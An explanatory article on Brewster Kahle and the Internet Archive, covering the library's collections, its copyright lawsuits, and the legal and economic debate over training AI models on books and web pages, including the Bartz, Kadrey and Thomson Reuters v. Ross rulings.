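# Brewster Kahle on AI companies training on web and library data

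## Who is Brewster Kahle, and why does his library matter to AI companies?

Brewster Kahle (born 1960) is an American computer engineer and the founder of the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library in San Francisco. The Archive has saved copies of web pages since 1996, and its best-known service, the Wayback Machine, shows those pages as they stood on past dates. It also scans printed books and periodicals, records television news, and collects music and old software. Most of this is free for the public to use. The Archive's stated aim is universal access to all knowledge. Kahle calls it "Alexandria 2.0" (Hew-Low, 2026, *My Journey Through San Francisco's Internet Archive*). He chose its headquarters, a former Christian Science church, partly because the columns look like those of the ancient Library of Alexandria.

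AI companies train their models on text, and the Archive has an enormous amount of it, some of which is very hard to find elsewhere. Kahle also has years of experience defending large-scale copying in court.

### Career

Kahle came to libraries from AI. He studied it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, and Danny Hillis, and graduated in 1982. In 2025 he gave an interview to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that helped defend the Archive in court and once had him on its board. He traced his career to a conversation in 1980, when a friend challenged him, as an idealist and a technologist, to describe something better that his technology could bring about. He thought of two things: protecting people's privacy and building a digital Library of Alexandria. The library seemed too obvious, so he tried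 privacy first, but gave up when he could not make chips that encrypted voice calls cheaply enough.

His chip-making skills, though, led him to Thinking Machines, a supercomputer company he helped launch. Its computers were massively parallel, meaning that many processors worked on one problem at once. The prospect of a machine big enough to search everything attracted Kahle. He worked there from 1983 to 1992, according to the IT History Society's *Brewster Kahle*, and developed WAIS (Wide Area Information Server), a pre-web system for publishing and searching documents over the internet. In 1992 he and Bruce Gilliat founded WAIS Inc. to bring publishers online, and they sold it to AOL three years later. In 1996 they started Alexa Internet, which catalogued the web, and they sold it to Amazon in 1999.

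Cataloguing the web takes a crawler, a program that loads a page, saves a copy and follows its links to other pages. Kahle founded the Archive in the same year as Alexa and began with web pages because he thought they were the most fragile medium. A web page usually sits on one machine, whose operator can change or delete it, while a printed book survives in many copies long after its publisher has gone. He planned to copy every page of every website every two months. A visit to AltaVista, the leading search engine before Google, had convinced him that this was possible, because its copy of the web was about the size of two Coke machines.

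Kahle spent more than a decade building machines to search and copy other people's documents in bulk, long before anyone sued an AI company for doing the same.

### What the Archive holds

The Internet Archive saved its one trillionth web page in October 2025, according to its *One Trillion Web Pages Archived* (2025). It captures 800 million pages a day, according to slides by its infrastructure manager, Edwards (2026). The slides also list 8.4 million books, which staff scanned at 22 centres around the world, 3.3 million news broadcasts, and 56 million items in the broader category of "texts". The collection totals more than 210 petabytes (210 million gigabytes) of unique data.

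In spring 2025, Kahle gave a slightly lower count of the printed matter, 8 million books and 5 million issues of periodicals, in *Libraries at Risk*, an EDUCAUSE interview for people who run technology in universities. He added that the text, without the page images, would fit on a thumb drive, and that a $1,500 Mac Mini could serve it to readers. The thumb drive claim is roughly right. A book of 100,000 words takes up about 600 kilobytes as plain text, so 8 million such books would take up about 5 terabytes, and compression can shrink that to a third or less. A large thumb drive holds one or two terabytes, so the books could fit on one, but adding the periodicals would make it tight.

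Kahle's point in this remark was about libraries, which he thinks should own and run their digital collections instead of renting access from large vendors. But the remark also explains why such a collection appeals to anyone building a language model. It contains something like 800 billion words of edited prose in a form that fits in a pocket.

Putting the text of printed pages on the thumb drive requires optical character recognition (OCR). A scan is only a picture, which a computer stores as a grid of dots. OCR software finds the letters in the picture and turns them into characters that a program can search, count or pass to a model. The Archive keeps the results as separate text files.

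Language models are trained on text. A model is a huge set of numbers used to turn a stretch of text into a guess about what comes next. During training, software runs a passage through the model, compares the guess with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right word more likely. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. Developers therefore want text that is plentiful, varied and well written, and that duplicates as little as possible of what they already have.

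Old print does well on all of these counts. Kahle told EFF that the Archive was digitising obscure newsletters from theological missions and decades of twentieth-century agricultural records. He said the farm records are newly useful because pests once confined to Mexico now turn up in Louisiana and Texas. A crawler limited to the live web will miss papers like these until somebody scans them.

Older material also has the advantage of predating AI-generated text. In a blog post from about 2023, Kahle wrote that the Archive's decades of human-made material "might become invaluable" as AI-generated content multiplies. He was proposing that AI companies partner with the Archive on a service to check chatbots' claims against its collections, so he had a reason to talk up their value, and he was thinking more about looking things up than about training. But the same reasoning applies to training,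 because developers can be sure that people wrote a newspaper from 1950, but not how many of the web pages they gather today were written by another model.

### Fair use and machine reading

Much of this material is still in copyright. An appeals court counted more than 3.2 million digital copies of copyrighted books on the Archive's site, while the Archive said in 2020 that it offered another 2.5 million books in the public domain, which anyone may download in full. For books in copyright, making a copy normally requires the owner's permission. The main exception in US law is fair use, which courts judge case by case on four factors:

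1. The purpose and character of the use. Judges ask whether the copier does something new with the work or merely supplies a replacement for it, and whether the use is commercial or serves non-profit education. Lawyers call a use that adds something new "transformative".
2. The nature of the work. A novel has stronger protection than a table of facts.
3. How much of the work the copier took, in relation to the whole.
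4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

No formula combines the factors, so courts have to use judgment in weighing them. In *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* (2024), the appeal ruling on the Archive's book lending, the Second Circuit called transformativeness the central question under the first factor. It contrasted the lending with a 2015 case in which Google had scanned whole books to build a searchable database but showed users only snippets. The same court had found Google's use fair because the database made the books useful in a new way. It had also warned that the authors would have had a strong claim if Google had opened the full scans to the public.

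Librarians and copyright lawyers call computer analysis of a work "non-consumptive use" when no person reads the work itself. Examples include counting how often a word appears in a million novels and building a search index. People disagree about whether training a model also counts, and the Archive has argued that training is fair use.

### Hachette v. Internet Archive

The lending case concerned people reading whole books. From 2011 the Archive worked with a non-profit partner that bought print books or accepted them as donations. Archive staff scanned each one, and the partner stored the paper copy in a shipping container, out of circulation. Anyone with a free account could then borrow the scan for up to fourteen days. Under this practice, called controlled digital lending, the Archive lent no more copies at a time than there were paper copies in storage. Encryption on the downloads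 was meant to stop borrowers from keeping or sharing them. The theory was that if a library may lend a paper book, it may lend a scan in its place.

In 2018 the Archive relaxed its limit on loans, adding one loan for each partner library that owned the same title and kept its own copy off the shelves. By the end of 2021, 62 libraries had joined. The Archive had no licence from the publishers, who were selling libraries their own e-books, often for a limited term or number of loans.

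On 24 March 2020, early in the pandemic, the Internet Archive suspended its waiting lists for 1.4 million books and explained the change in *Announcing a National Emergency Library to Provide Digitized Books to Students* (2020). Up to 10,000 people could then borrow the same scan at once. Kahle presented this as a library system helping people who had to learn at home. Authors could ask the Archive to remove their books, but some objected to having to ask. One author and illustrator commented under the announcement that royalties were her only remaining income because schools had cancelled her visits.

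Four large publishers (Hachette, HarperCollins, Wiley and Penguin Random House) sued the Archive on 1 June 2020 over 127 titles. The Archive brought back its lending limits on 16 June, two weeks earlier than planned. On 24 March 2023 a federal district court in New York ruled for the publishers on all four fair use factors, and on 4 September 2024 the Second Circuit upheld the ruling. The appeal judges wrote that the scans serve "the same exact purpose as the originals" and compete directly with the publishers' e-books.

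Kahle and his colleagues told KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, that the emergency library did not provoke the suit and that the publishers had planned it earlier. The emergency library did not decide the outcome, as the appeal judges focused on ordinary one-to-one lending and found that unlawful too. In The Scholarly Kitchen, Roger Schonfeld, who works on library strategy at the non-profit Ithaka, put part of the blame on the library world. He argued that rallying cries and overstatement can work in lobbying, but that a fair use strategy means taking calculated risks based on neutral legal advice. He doubted that the movement's leaders had kept their lobbying separate from their legal strategy.

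After the appeal, Kahle wrote that the Archive had already removed more than 500,000 books from lending and would have to remove many more. In December 2024 the Internet Archive (2024) announced it would not go to the Supreme Court, which ended the case and triggered a payment to the publishers. The sum is secret, but the publishers' trade association said it would "substantially" cover their legal costs, according to Publishers Weekly's *Internet Archive Copyright Case Ends Without Supreme Court Review* (2024).

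Removing a book from lending does not delete its text from the Archive's disks, which matters for AI. Kahle wrote that the Archive would go on preserving the books and that millions of scans would stay open to people with print disabilities. Because the ruling dealt with copies for people to read, it left the Google decision in place and did not settle which machine uses of the same scans are legal.

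Universal, Sony and other record companies filed a second suit in August 2023 over the Great 78 Project, the Archive's effort to digitise old 78-rpm records, as Bloomberg Law's *Sony, Universal Music Settle Internet Archive Copyright Suit* (2025) reports. The two sides told the court on 15 September 2025 that they had settled. Music Business Worldwide's *Labels settle copyright lawsuit against Internet Archive over streaming of vintage vinyl* describes the terms as confidential.

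### Who speaks for the Archive

Kahle, the Archive's policy staff, and Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, have all taken positions on AI, and press reports tend not to distinguish among them. Kahle gives interviews and writes signed blog posts. The policy staff write the formal legal arguments. Graham speaks mostly about the web collection and the people who use or block it.

Graham and Kahle emphasize different things. Graham's Techdirt article, *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026), replied to news publishers that had begun blocking the Archive for fear that AI companies were using it as a back door. He wrote that the Wayback Machine "is built for human readers" and that his team works to keep bulk scrapers out. Kahle, talking to EFF about scanned print, wanted the collections to reach "a generation that's used to talking to machines". A library can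 consistently do both, and neither quote alone gives the Internet Archive's full view of AI.

Paraphrases can also go further than Kahle's recorded words. In KQED's 2025 programme, a presenter said Kahle thinks copyright law favours publishers too much and that lawmakers should relax it so that AI companies can operate more easily. In the recording that follows, Kahle says only that there is no regulatory clarity, that about 80 lawsuits are under way, and that the side with more lawyers will win, which will leave "just a few gigantic players". Someone who wanted stricter rules for AI companies could make the same complaint, though Kahle may well have said more off the air.

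## Is training on books and web pages a kind of reading that the law allows?

The Internet Archive's policy staff have argued since 2023 that the law allows training on books and web pages, at least in the United States. Kahle has defended fair use in general but has been less explicit about training. Two American trial judges sided with AI companies in 2025. In 2026, the first American appeals court to rule on training sided with a copyright owner, though the AI in that case was not a chatbot.

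### "Let the robots read"

On 19 April 2023 the US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, held an online session on AI and written works. Peter Routhier, the Archive's policy counsel, spent most of his three minutes describing how AI helps the Archive digitise government documents. Near the end he added, according to the Office's transcript, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Literary Works, Including Software, Listening Session* (2023), "We should let the robots read."

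Later that month, Routhier turned the plea into a legal claim, writing on the Archive's blog that letting the robots read is "both sensible and lawful as a matter of US copyright law". His main argument concerned the open web, where every forum post and home page with a little originality has an owner, because copyright arises without registration. Millions of people, perhaps billions, wrote the text that developers train on. Routhier thought it neither possible nor sensible to identify them all, let alone negotiate with each, before development could continue. He pointed out that the European Union already allows such training, though owners can opt out of commercial uses.

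The argument is strong for forum posts but weak for books, whose publishers are easy to find. Keith Kupferschmid, head of the Copyright Alliance, a lobby group for copyright owners, told the same session that owners were already selling licences for computer analysis of their works. Sy Damle, a lawyer speaking for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, countered that models need so much text that even collective licensing cannot work. Missing owners are not themselves a fair use factor, but they can matter to the fourth factor, market harm, because training can hardly damage a licensing market that nobody can run.

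### The Archive's filings in Washington and London

The Archive set out a fuller position in written comments to the Copyright Office on 30 October 2023. Lila Bailey, also on its policy staff, summarised them on the blog. Existing law is adequate, Bailey wrote, because fair use is flexible and courts had already applied it to earlier kinds of machine learning. She gave three principles:

1. Governments should regulate AI as a whole and not through copyright alone. If AI costs people their jobs, retraining is a better answer than new copyrights. (Bailey also warned that new licensing markets could entrench large firms.)
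2. New copyright rules should not reduce the public's access to information.
3. Libraries and universities must be able to go on offering reliable sources, and should be able to offer generative AI tools as well.

Much of this came from the Library Copyright Alliance, a coalition of American library associations, whose principles on AI the Archive endorsed. The coalition filed its own *LCA Comments on the Inquiry Concerning AI and Copyright* (2023) on the same day and also opposed new legislation. The Archive adopted the coalition's view that collecting data and making "nonconsumptive uses" of it for training "will generally be a fair use", which leaves room for exceptions.

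In the filing, the Archive also wanted legislators to draft transparency rules carefully, so that the rules would not discourage AI companies from disclosing where their data came from. A regular donor objected in the comments under the Internet Archive announcement that this sounded like asking permission first and promising honesty later, which the donor called a familiar form of regulatory capture. The objection has some force, because although a company that fears lawsuits has a reason to hide its sources, that could equally be an argument for making disclosure compulsory.

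The Archive asked for less in Britain. British law has no general fair use rule, but it lets researchers mine text for non-commercial purposes. In February 2025 the Archive replied to a government consultation on AI and copyright, and Bailey described the reply in a post (Internet Archive, 2025). She complained that a library must rescan a book for each new research project, and urged the government to keep an exception for non-commercial mining and make it less burdensome. She called the British newspapers' joint front-page campaign on AI and copyright a "stunt", but she requested nothing specific for commercial developers in her post.

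### What Kahle has said himself

Kahle's clearest statement on the subject is *Protect Fair Use, Especially Now*, a short signed post published by the Internet Archive on 14 May 2025. He wrote, "Recent writings about generative AI could substantially undermine fair use", and said this could also harm libraries and the people they serve. He asked for readers to have the same rights online as offline.

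Kahle did not identify the writings. He probably meant a report on AI training that the Copyright Office had released five days earlier in a "pre-publication" version. He sat on one of the Office's advisory committees, and he mentioned in his post the "turmoil" around the Office, whose director the Trump administration had dismissed the day after the report came out. He may also have had other writings in mind.

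The Copyright Office's report would have given a librarian reasons to worry. The Office concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. It thought that copying whole works, as libraries routinely do when they digitise books, generally weighs against fair use. But according to Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues*, it also accepted that a transformative purpose can make whole copies reasonable.

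The Office also endorsed a theory called market dilution. Under this theory, a model trained on romance novels can harm the market for a particular romance by helping people produce thousands of others, even if none copies a line of it. The law professor Edward Lee argued in *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* (2025) that the theory is unconstitutional, and noted that the Office had conceded it was in "uncharted territory".

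Kahle seems to fear that a precedent set against AI companies will later be applied to libraries. His allies at EFF argue that the law should keep protecting archives even if courts limit training. That argument would spare the Archive from defending every AI company, but it depends on judges accepting EFF's distinction between archiving and training.

We found no direct statement by Kahle that training is fair use or that a machine counts as a reader, though he gives many interviews and may have made one. On the evidence so far, "let the robots read" is Routhier's slogan, not Kahle's.

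### How far the comparison with reading goes

Copyright gives authors control over copying but not over reading. Someone who reads a book in a library makes no copy and needs no permission, but a computer must copy a text before it can process it. People who compare training to reading are therefore trying to persuade judges that these copies matter no more than reading does.

Some people think developers shouldn't have to rely on fair use at all. The Copia Institute, a think tank linked to the news site Techdirt, told the Copyright Office that copyright should never limit how people consume works, including with software. Techdirt's *Wherein The Copia Institute Tells The Copyright Office There’s No Place* sets out the argument. Terry Hart, the lawyer for the Association of American Publishers, argued instead at the 2023 session that a copy for a machine is still a copy, so a developer needs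 a legal justification for making it, which fair use may or may not provide. The judges in the main training cases have approached the question as Hart does.

Earlier courts readily accepted that excuse, as the legal scholar James Grimmelmann recounted in *Copyright for Literate Robots* (2016). Besides Google's book database, judges allowed a company to store student essays to detect plagiarism, and a group of university libraries to make their scanned books searchable, largely because nobody was reading the copies for what the authors had expressed. Grimmelmann thought courts had exempted robot readers almost by accident, with the odd result that a company may not need permission to copy a million books for its computers, while a person who wants a copy of one book to read does.

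Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, told the 2023 session that gathering training data was "a classic form of non-expressive use" under these same cases. But he distinguished language models, which write prose, from plagiarism checkers, which return a match, and search engines, which return a page number. A large language model may also have memorised enough of its training text to reproduce protected passages. Sag suggested making memorisation less likely by removing duplicates from the data and keeping models small relative to it.

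Damle told the same session that a model stores statistical facts about language, not the works themselves. He cited a test in which researchers tried to make an image generator reproduce 350,000 of its training pictures and succeeded with about 100, or 0.03 percent. However, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that one of Meta's models had memorised the first Harry Potter book almost entirely, though the models they tested had not memorised most books. The donor who criticised the Archive's filing had asked what "nonconsumptive" could mean for a system that records "every computable aspect" of a work. That description overstates what models keep, but it is close to accurate for a very famous book.

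PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Google compared training to an art student taking inspiration from a gallery. The Copyright Office had already rejected this kind of comparison in its 2025 report. It noted that people remember books imperfectly, while a developer makes perfect copies and analyses them almost instantly. It added that fair use would not let a student copy every book in the library to learn from them.

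Finally, a model's output can compete with the books it learned from. In its reply comments of December 2023, the Copyright Alliance (2023) argued that a transformative purpose does not settle whether a use is fair. It relied on a Supreme Court ruling from that year against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which had licensed to a magazine a portrait that Warhol based on another artist's photograph. The licence served much the same purpose as the photograph. At the April session, the News Media Alliance, which represents publishers, had already complained that readers have no reason to click through to a newspaper if a chatbot repeats its news. Judges have taken competition more seriously than any other objection to training.

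### Bartz and Kadrey

Three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Anthropic had bought print books in bulk, cut off their spines, scanned the pages and thrown away the paper. It had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, ruled separately on the scanning and the downloading.

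Judge Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training was fair use. He likened the model to a reader who hopes to become a writer, and said the authors' complaint was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce competing books. He also found that scanning the purchased books was fair use, because each digital copy replaced a paper one, saved space and was easier to search. But he ruled that Anthropic had no right to stock a permanent "central library" with pirated books, a distinction Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) draws in its full headline. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026.

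The authors had not alleged that Claude gave its users infringing copies of their books, and Alsup said such a claim would have made this a different case. His ruling therefore leaves the problem of memorised text largely open.

Within a week, the Internet Archive welcomed the decision in a post, *A Win for Fair Use Is a Win for Libraries* (2025). The post presents the ruling as support for "non-commercial, transformative" copying, although Anthropic is a commercial company, and it doesn't mention the pirated books. Its one reservation is about the weight Alsup gave to the destruction of the paper originals. A library exists to keep its books, so a right to scan them is of little use if it depends on destroying them.

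Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors over the training of its Llama models. He also found training highly transformative. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that he therefore thought the plaintiffs could prevail only by winning decisively on market harm, and that they had offered no real evidence of it. Chhabria wrote that this left him "no choice", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Fair Use Loss to Meta Shows Copyright Plaintiffs How to Win* (2025), and he came close to telling future plaintiffs what evidence to bring.

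Chhabria wanted proof that a model floods the market with rival works. He rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren because no child can produce countless competing books in moments. The two judges also treated piracy differently. Meta had also taken books from pirate sites, but Chhabria considered the downloading together with its ultimate purpose, training, whereas Alsup had treated the pirated library as a separate use.

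Both companies won on training, so PYMNTS overstated the difference when it called these "opposite rulings". But Chhabria's reasoning is much more useful to authors than Alsup's, and it resembles the Copyright Office's theory of market dilution. If other judges adopt his reasoning, a company's right to train on novels could depend on sales figures.

### The first appeals ruling

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first US appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' database, Westlaw. A contractor wrote the training data, about 25,000 memos that paired legal questions with passages from court opinions. The contractor based many of the questions on Westlaw's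 headnotes, its editors' short summaries of points of law.

Ross lost. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the court that Ross had used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose" and had aspired to be a direct competitor. Yet Ross's search engine never showed users the headnotes, only passages from judicial opinions, which nobody owns. The ruling is awkward for the Archive's position because it means that a developer can infringe even if no human reader ever sees the copied text.

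The court stressed that Ross's system was not generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested in generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026) of the Copyright Alliance thinks the ruling is bad news for generative AI companies, in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The Authors Alliance, which represents authors who favour wide access to their work, objected to the ruling. Its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the court's handling of merger, the rule that nobody can own a phrase if there are only a few ways to express the idea behind it.

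A general chatbot does not compete with a novel as directly as Ross competed with Westlaw. It may compete more directly with a newspaper, an encyclopedia or a travel guide. None of these three cases concerned ordinary web pages, so Routhier's argument about the web's countless owners did not come up.

### Why a model may have the scan when a reader may not

The Anthropic ruling looks perverse next to the Archive's defeat in *Hachette*. Both organisations scanned whole books without asking. Anthropic won on the scanning although it destroyed the paper copies, while the non-profit Archive kept its copies and lost, even though the appeals judges accepted that its lending was non-commercial.

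Anthropic and the Archive differed in who could read their scans. Alsup noted no evidence that Anthropic's digital copies were "shown, shared, or sold outside the company". The Archive lent its scans to the public, and a reader who borrows a free scan may well be a lost sale. Training a model doesn't replace a reader's purchase in the same way, although the developer might have bought a licence and the model's output might reduce the author's sales later. Grimmelmann had described this odd difference between human and machine readers nine years before the ruling.

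*Hachette* is also the stronger precedent, because it binds the federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, while Alsup's decision binds no other judge. Anthropic settled, so no appeals court will review that decision. Alsup might well have ruled against the Archive's lending too, since he relied heavily on Anthropic not sharing its scans.

If both decisions are right, the Archive would have a stronger legal case for training a model on its own scans of copyrighted books than for lending one of those scans to a reader. Its case for giving the scans to an AI company would be less certain, because it would then be distributing copies.

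## Who does Kahle think should profit from AI built on library collections?

Kahle wants many authors, publishers, libraries and start-ups to benefit from AI, and he fears that a few huge companies will take nearly all the gains. He talks about this far more often than about whether training is legal, and in 2009 he made much the same complaint about Google's book scanning. He is vaguer about how an author would get paid when a model learns from a book.

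### The Google Books settlement

Groups representing authors and publishers sued Google in 2005 for scanning library books without permission. In October 2008 the two sides proposed a settlement that would have turned Google's search tool into a bookshop. In *Google aims to monopolize the printed word*, Kahle (2009) urged the court to reject the settlement. The article first ran in the Washington Post, and The Laboratorium's *GBS Blogging* (2009) praised its brief explanation of how a lawsuit could create a monopoly.

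The case was a class action, a lawsuit in which a few plaintiffs can settle for everyone in the same position, except people who opt out. Authors who came forward would get $60 per title. But many books are "orphan works", still in copyright but with no owner anyone can find, and a missing owner can't opt out. Google would therefore get a permanent licence to scan these books and sell access to them without asking anybody. Kahle cited an estimate that out-of-print orphans made up 50 to 70 percent of books published after 1923.

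Nobody else would get that licence. The Internet Archive told the court in January 2010 that a rival who copied the same orphan works could owe up to $150,000 per work, a risk it said no responsible non-profit could take. A new Book Rights Registry would also set prices with Google. Kahle said the result would be two "court-sanctioned monopolies".

The Archive wanted to use orphan works too. In 2009 it asked the judge, Denny Chin, to give other scanners the same protection as Google, according to Publishers Weekly's *Internet Archive Latest to Object to Google Settlement*. The Bookseller reports that Chin refused to let the Archive intervene but left it free to object. By 2010 the Archive was siding with the missing owners, arguing that the settlement should leave them out unless they chose to join.

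The Archive's 2010 brief also mentioned "non-display" uses, which are much the same as non-consumptive use. The Archive worried that Google would use them to build profiles of its users. But AI training would probably also count as a non-display use, so the deal could have given Google alone a safe right to train on millions of orphan books.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin defended the settlement in an article quoted in The Laboratorium's *GBS* (2009). He argued that it would open orphan works to readers and set aside revenue for their owners, giving them a reason to come forward. Grimmelmann (2011) was enthusiastic about the library but concerned that one company might control it.

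Chin rejected the settlement in March 2011. The lawsuit resumed and led to the 2015 fair use ruling in Google's favour. Kahle had complained that a settlement would stop the case from helping to define fair use for the digital age. His complaint was reasonable, because AI companies now rely heavily on that ruling. But without the settlement, readers never got the full access to orphan books that Brin had promised.

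### "A game with many winners"

By 2025 Kahle was using this phrase to describe the market he wanted, though at first he wasn't talking about AI. In his spring interview with EDUCAUSE he described a publishing world with many authors, some of whom earn money while others, such as academics, just want readers. It would also have small publishers, local newspapers, booksellers and libraries that lend to one another. He blamed the lack of such a world partly on weak antitrust enforcement since the 1980s, and also on libraries for spending their budgets on large aggregators, including non-profits such as JSTOR and HathiTrust.

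He returned to antitrust in September, telling EFF that the relaxation of American competition law was the big thing he may have got wrong when he started out in 1980. He said a small idea could become popular on the early web without a gatekeeper's approval, whereas in the toy business of his youth it was almost impossible to get a new toy onto shop shelves. Two months later he told the technology site Ars Technica that copyright should be "re-architected" so that authors and publishers get paid.

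Kahle applied this view to AI most fully in April 2026, when a journalist at the Canadian news site The Tyee asked whether he minded AI transcription software. "We're way into AI," he replied (Mooney, 2026, *Brewster Kahle Is a Creative Force*). He said he was "all for AI tools and technologies" if policies kept them from producing "just a few gigantic winners". He worried that Canada would do nothing and end up depending on American or Chinese giants. He disliked industrial policies that favour Big Tech, but also said publishing conglomerates caused many of the problems behind the scenes.

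*The Internet Archive at 30*, a Future Knowledge podcast conversation recorded that September, discussed how libraries can use AI while remaining stewards of knowledge.

Lawsuits are part of the same worry, which is why Kahle told KQED that the side with more lawyers will win. The Archive's 2010 brief shows why that is plausible. Damages for copying a single book can reach $150,000. A rich company can take that risk and hope to win or settle, but a start-up may go out of business before a court decides whether it was right.

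Antitrust explains less about AI than about publishing. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, and breaking up a publisher would not help a small company pay for it. But Kahle's hopes don't depend on small companies training such models. He mostly talks about using AI to search and explain library collections, which costs far less, and the main obstacle there may well be permission to use the material.

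### What Kahle wants to build

Kahle's most specific proposal is a fact-checking service he described on the Archive's blog in about 2023. He called it an "anti-hallucination" add-on, after chatbots' tendency to state invented facts with confidence. The software would pick out the claims in a chatbot's answer and search the Archive's books, newspapers, broadcasts and old web pages for evidence on each one. It would then show the reader which sources support each claim and which contradict it.

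Kahle thought this was feasible because the Archive already did something similar for Wikipedia. By then its software and volunteers had repaired 17 million broken links and connected a million statements to specific pages in more than 250,000 books. By April 2026, he told Mooney, they had repaired 26 million links. But checking a chatbot is much harder, because the software has to find a relevant source and work out whether it supports the answer. On Wikipedia, an editor has usually named the source already, so the software only has to find a copy. Kahle said the project needed partners and money, and it seems to have remained a proposal.

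In the same post he imagined a public AI research laboratory that could mine large collections "without rights issues arising", but he didn't explain how. One way would be to use material that nobody owns, and his next sentence was about collecting the publications of the world's democracies. He saw roles for governments, philanthropists, engineers and humanities scholars, but didn't say who would run the laboratory.

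Democracy's Library, the collection of government publications, is much further along. It is meant to gather documents from national, state and local governments and offer them in bulk, so that others can build services on them. Kahle told EFF that Internet Archive Canada, working with the University of Toronto and other universities, has digitised all of the Canadian federal government's printed publications. It has also worked with the national library to save government websites. In the United States, the Archive and its partners have copied federal websites around every presidential election since 2008. American Libraries' *Newsmaker* (2025) reports that the Archive had begun livestreaming its scanning of government microfiche.

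Gazetteer SF's *Brewster Kahle’s Memory Palace* says the Archive offers documents from more than 50 government organisations. The project still had staff in September 2026, when staff member Merrilee Proffitt appeared on Future Knowledge's *The Fight for the Public Record*.

Government publications are probably the least risky part of the Archive's collection for an AI developer. Works by the US federal government are in the public domain in the United States, so a start-up can train on them as freely as Google can. But Canadian government publications and some state and local documents are under copyright. A model trained only on official reports also can't learn much about novels or ordinary conversation.

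Kahle describes his hopes for start-ups most clearly when he discusses Canada, where the Archive's sister library holds material from about 300 institutions. He told Mooney that AI could make river surveys and decades of fish studies more useful to researchers and the public. He said start-ups could build such tools "still under copyright rules", and that new businesses would flourish in Canada. The scans and full-text search exist, but he didn't name any start-up using them this way.

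Kahle told EFF that Internet Archive Europe, another separate library, is meant to contribute "publicly oriented values driven AI technology". He gave no example of a product.

These projects would benefit more of the people who build and use AI tools. Only the fact-checking service would do much for writers, by sending readers back to their work, but it wouldn't pay them directly.

### How authors would get paid

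Kahle has said for years that he isn't asking for everything to be free. *Internet Archive guy slams Google book settlement* (Needle, 2009) reports that he called for a system of "vending and lending" online works at a software industry conference in May 2009. In 2025 he told EDUCAUSE that there was enough money in the system to pay authors, though he gave no figures.

Kahle's main plan is for libraries to spend their money on e-books they can keep, especially from small publishers, instead of renting them. Most of the money then goes to the authors, he told American Libraries. The Internet Archive already buys e-books from the few publishers that will sell them. This would help authors who sell to libraries, but the money pays for a copy to lend, not for AI training. An AI company could benefit from the book without buying anything.

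An alternative is to make AI companies buy licences. Bailey's 2023 warning about entrenching large firms applies here, because small developers may not be able to afford the fees and small owners may have too little material to sell.

There is decent evidence that a market in licences can shut out libraries as well as start-ups. Reddit has licensed its users' posts to Google and OpenAI, and Filmmaker Magazine reports that free copies in the Wayback Machine threatened the exclusivity Reddit was selling. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year, twice the Internet Archive's budget. Reddit and the New York Times have since begun blocking the Wayback Machine, its director says in the Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Director* (2026).

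Books could be even more expensive. At the $60 per title in the Google settlement, the Archive's 3.2 million scans of copyrighted books would cost $192 million, or more than six years of the Archive's budget. At $3,000 per title, roughly what Anthropic paid to settle with authors, they would cost $9.6 billion. Neither figure is a market price for training. A small developer could license fewer books, but it would then have a worse collection than its largest competitors.

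Authors can reply that free use already makes the largest companies richer and leaves writers with nothing. Kahle made a similar complaint about open-source software before ChatGPT came out. In an interview for Nieman Lab's *After 25 years, Brewster Kahle and the Internet Archive are still working*, he criticised companies such as Google and Facebook for exploiting a loophole in open-source licences. The licences required anyone who distributed improved software to share the improvements, but a company that ran the software on its own servers never distributed it. "And so you get to leverage everybody else's work without sharing," he said.

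The Anthropic settlement shows how little the present system pays for training. The $1.5 billion comes to about $3,000 per book, before legal fees, for nearly half a million books. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files. The agreement covers only Anthropic's past conduct, so it does not license future training, and authors can still sue over the models' output.

The settlement payments were for piracy, not training, so authors whose books Anthropic had only bought and scanned got nothing. Many of the seven million pirated files also led to no payment, partly because some were duplicates and a book qualified only if someone had registered it with the Copyright Office in time. Publishers generally share the money with authors.

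The settlement also supports Kahle's fear about lawsuits. Anthropic could pay $1.5 billion and carry on, which very few companies could do.

Both sides can be right, because licensing can lock out small developers while free use leaves authors unpaid, and the largest AI companies do well either way. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) make roughly this argument in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*. They work for Public Knowledge, an advocacy group for an open internet, and Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences. They write that under the web's old bargain, publishers supplied material and platforms sent back credit and visitors. Kahle described the same exchange in 2009, when he accused Google of abandoning it by turning book search into a shop.

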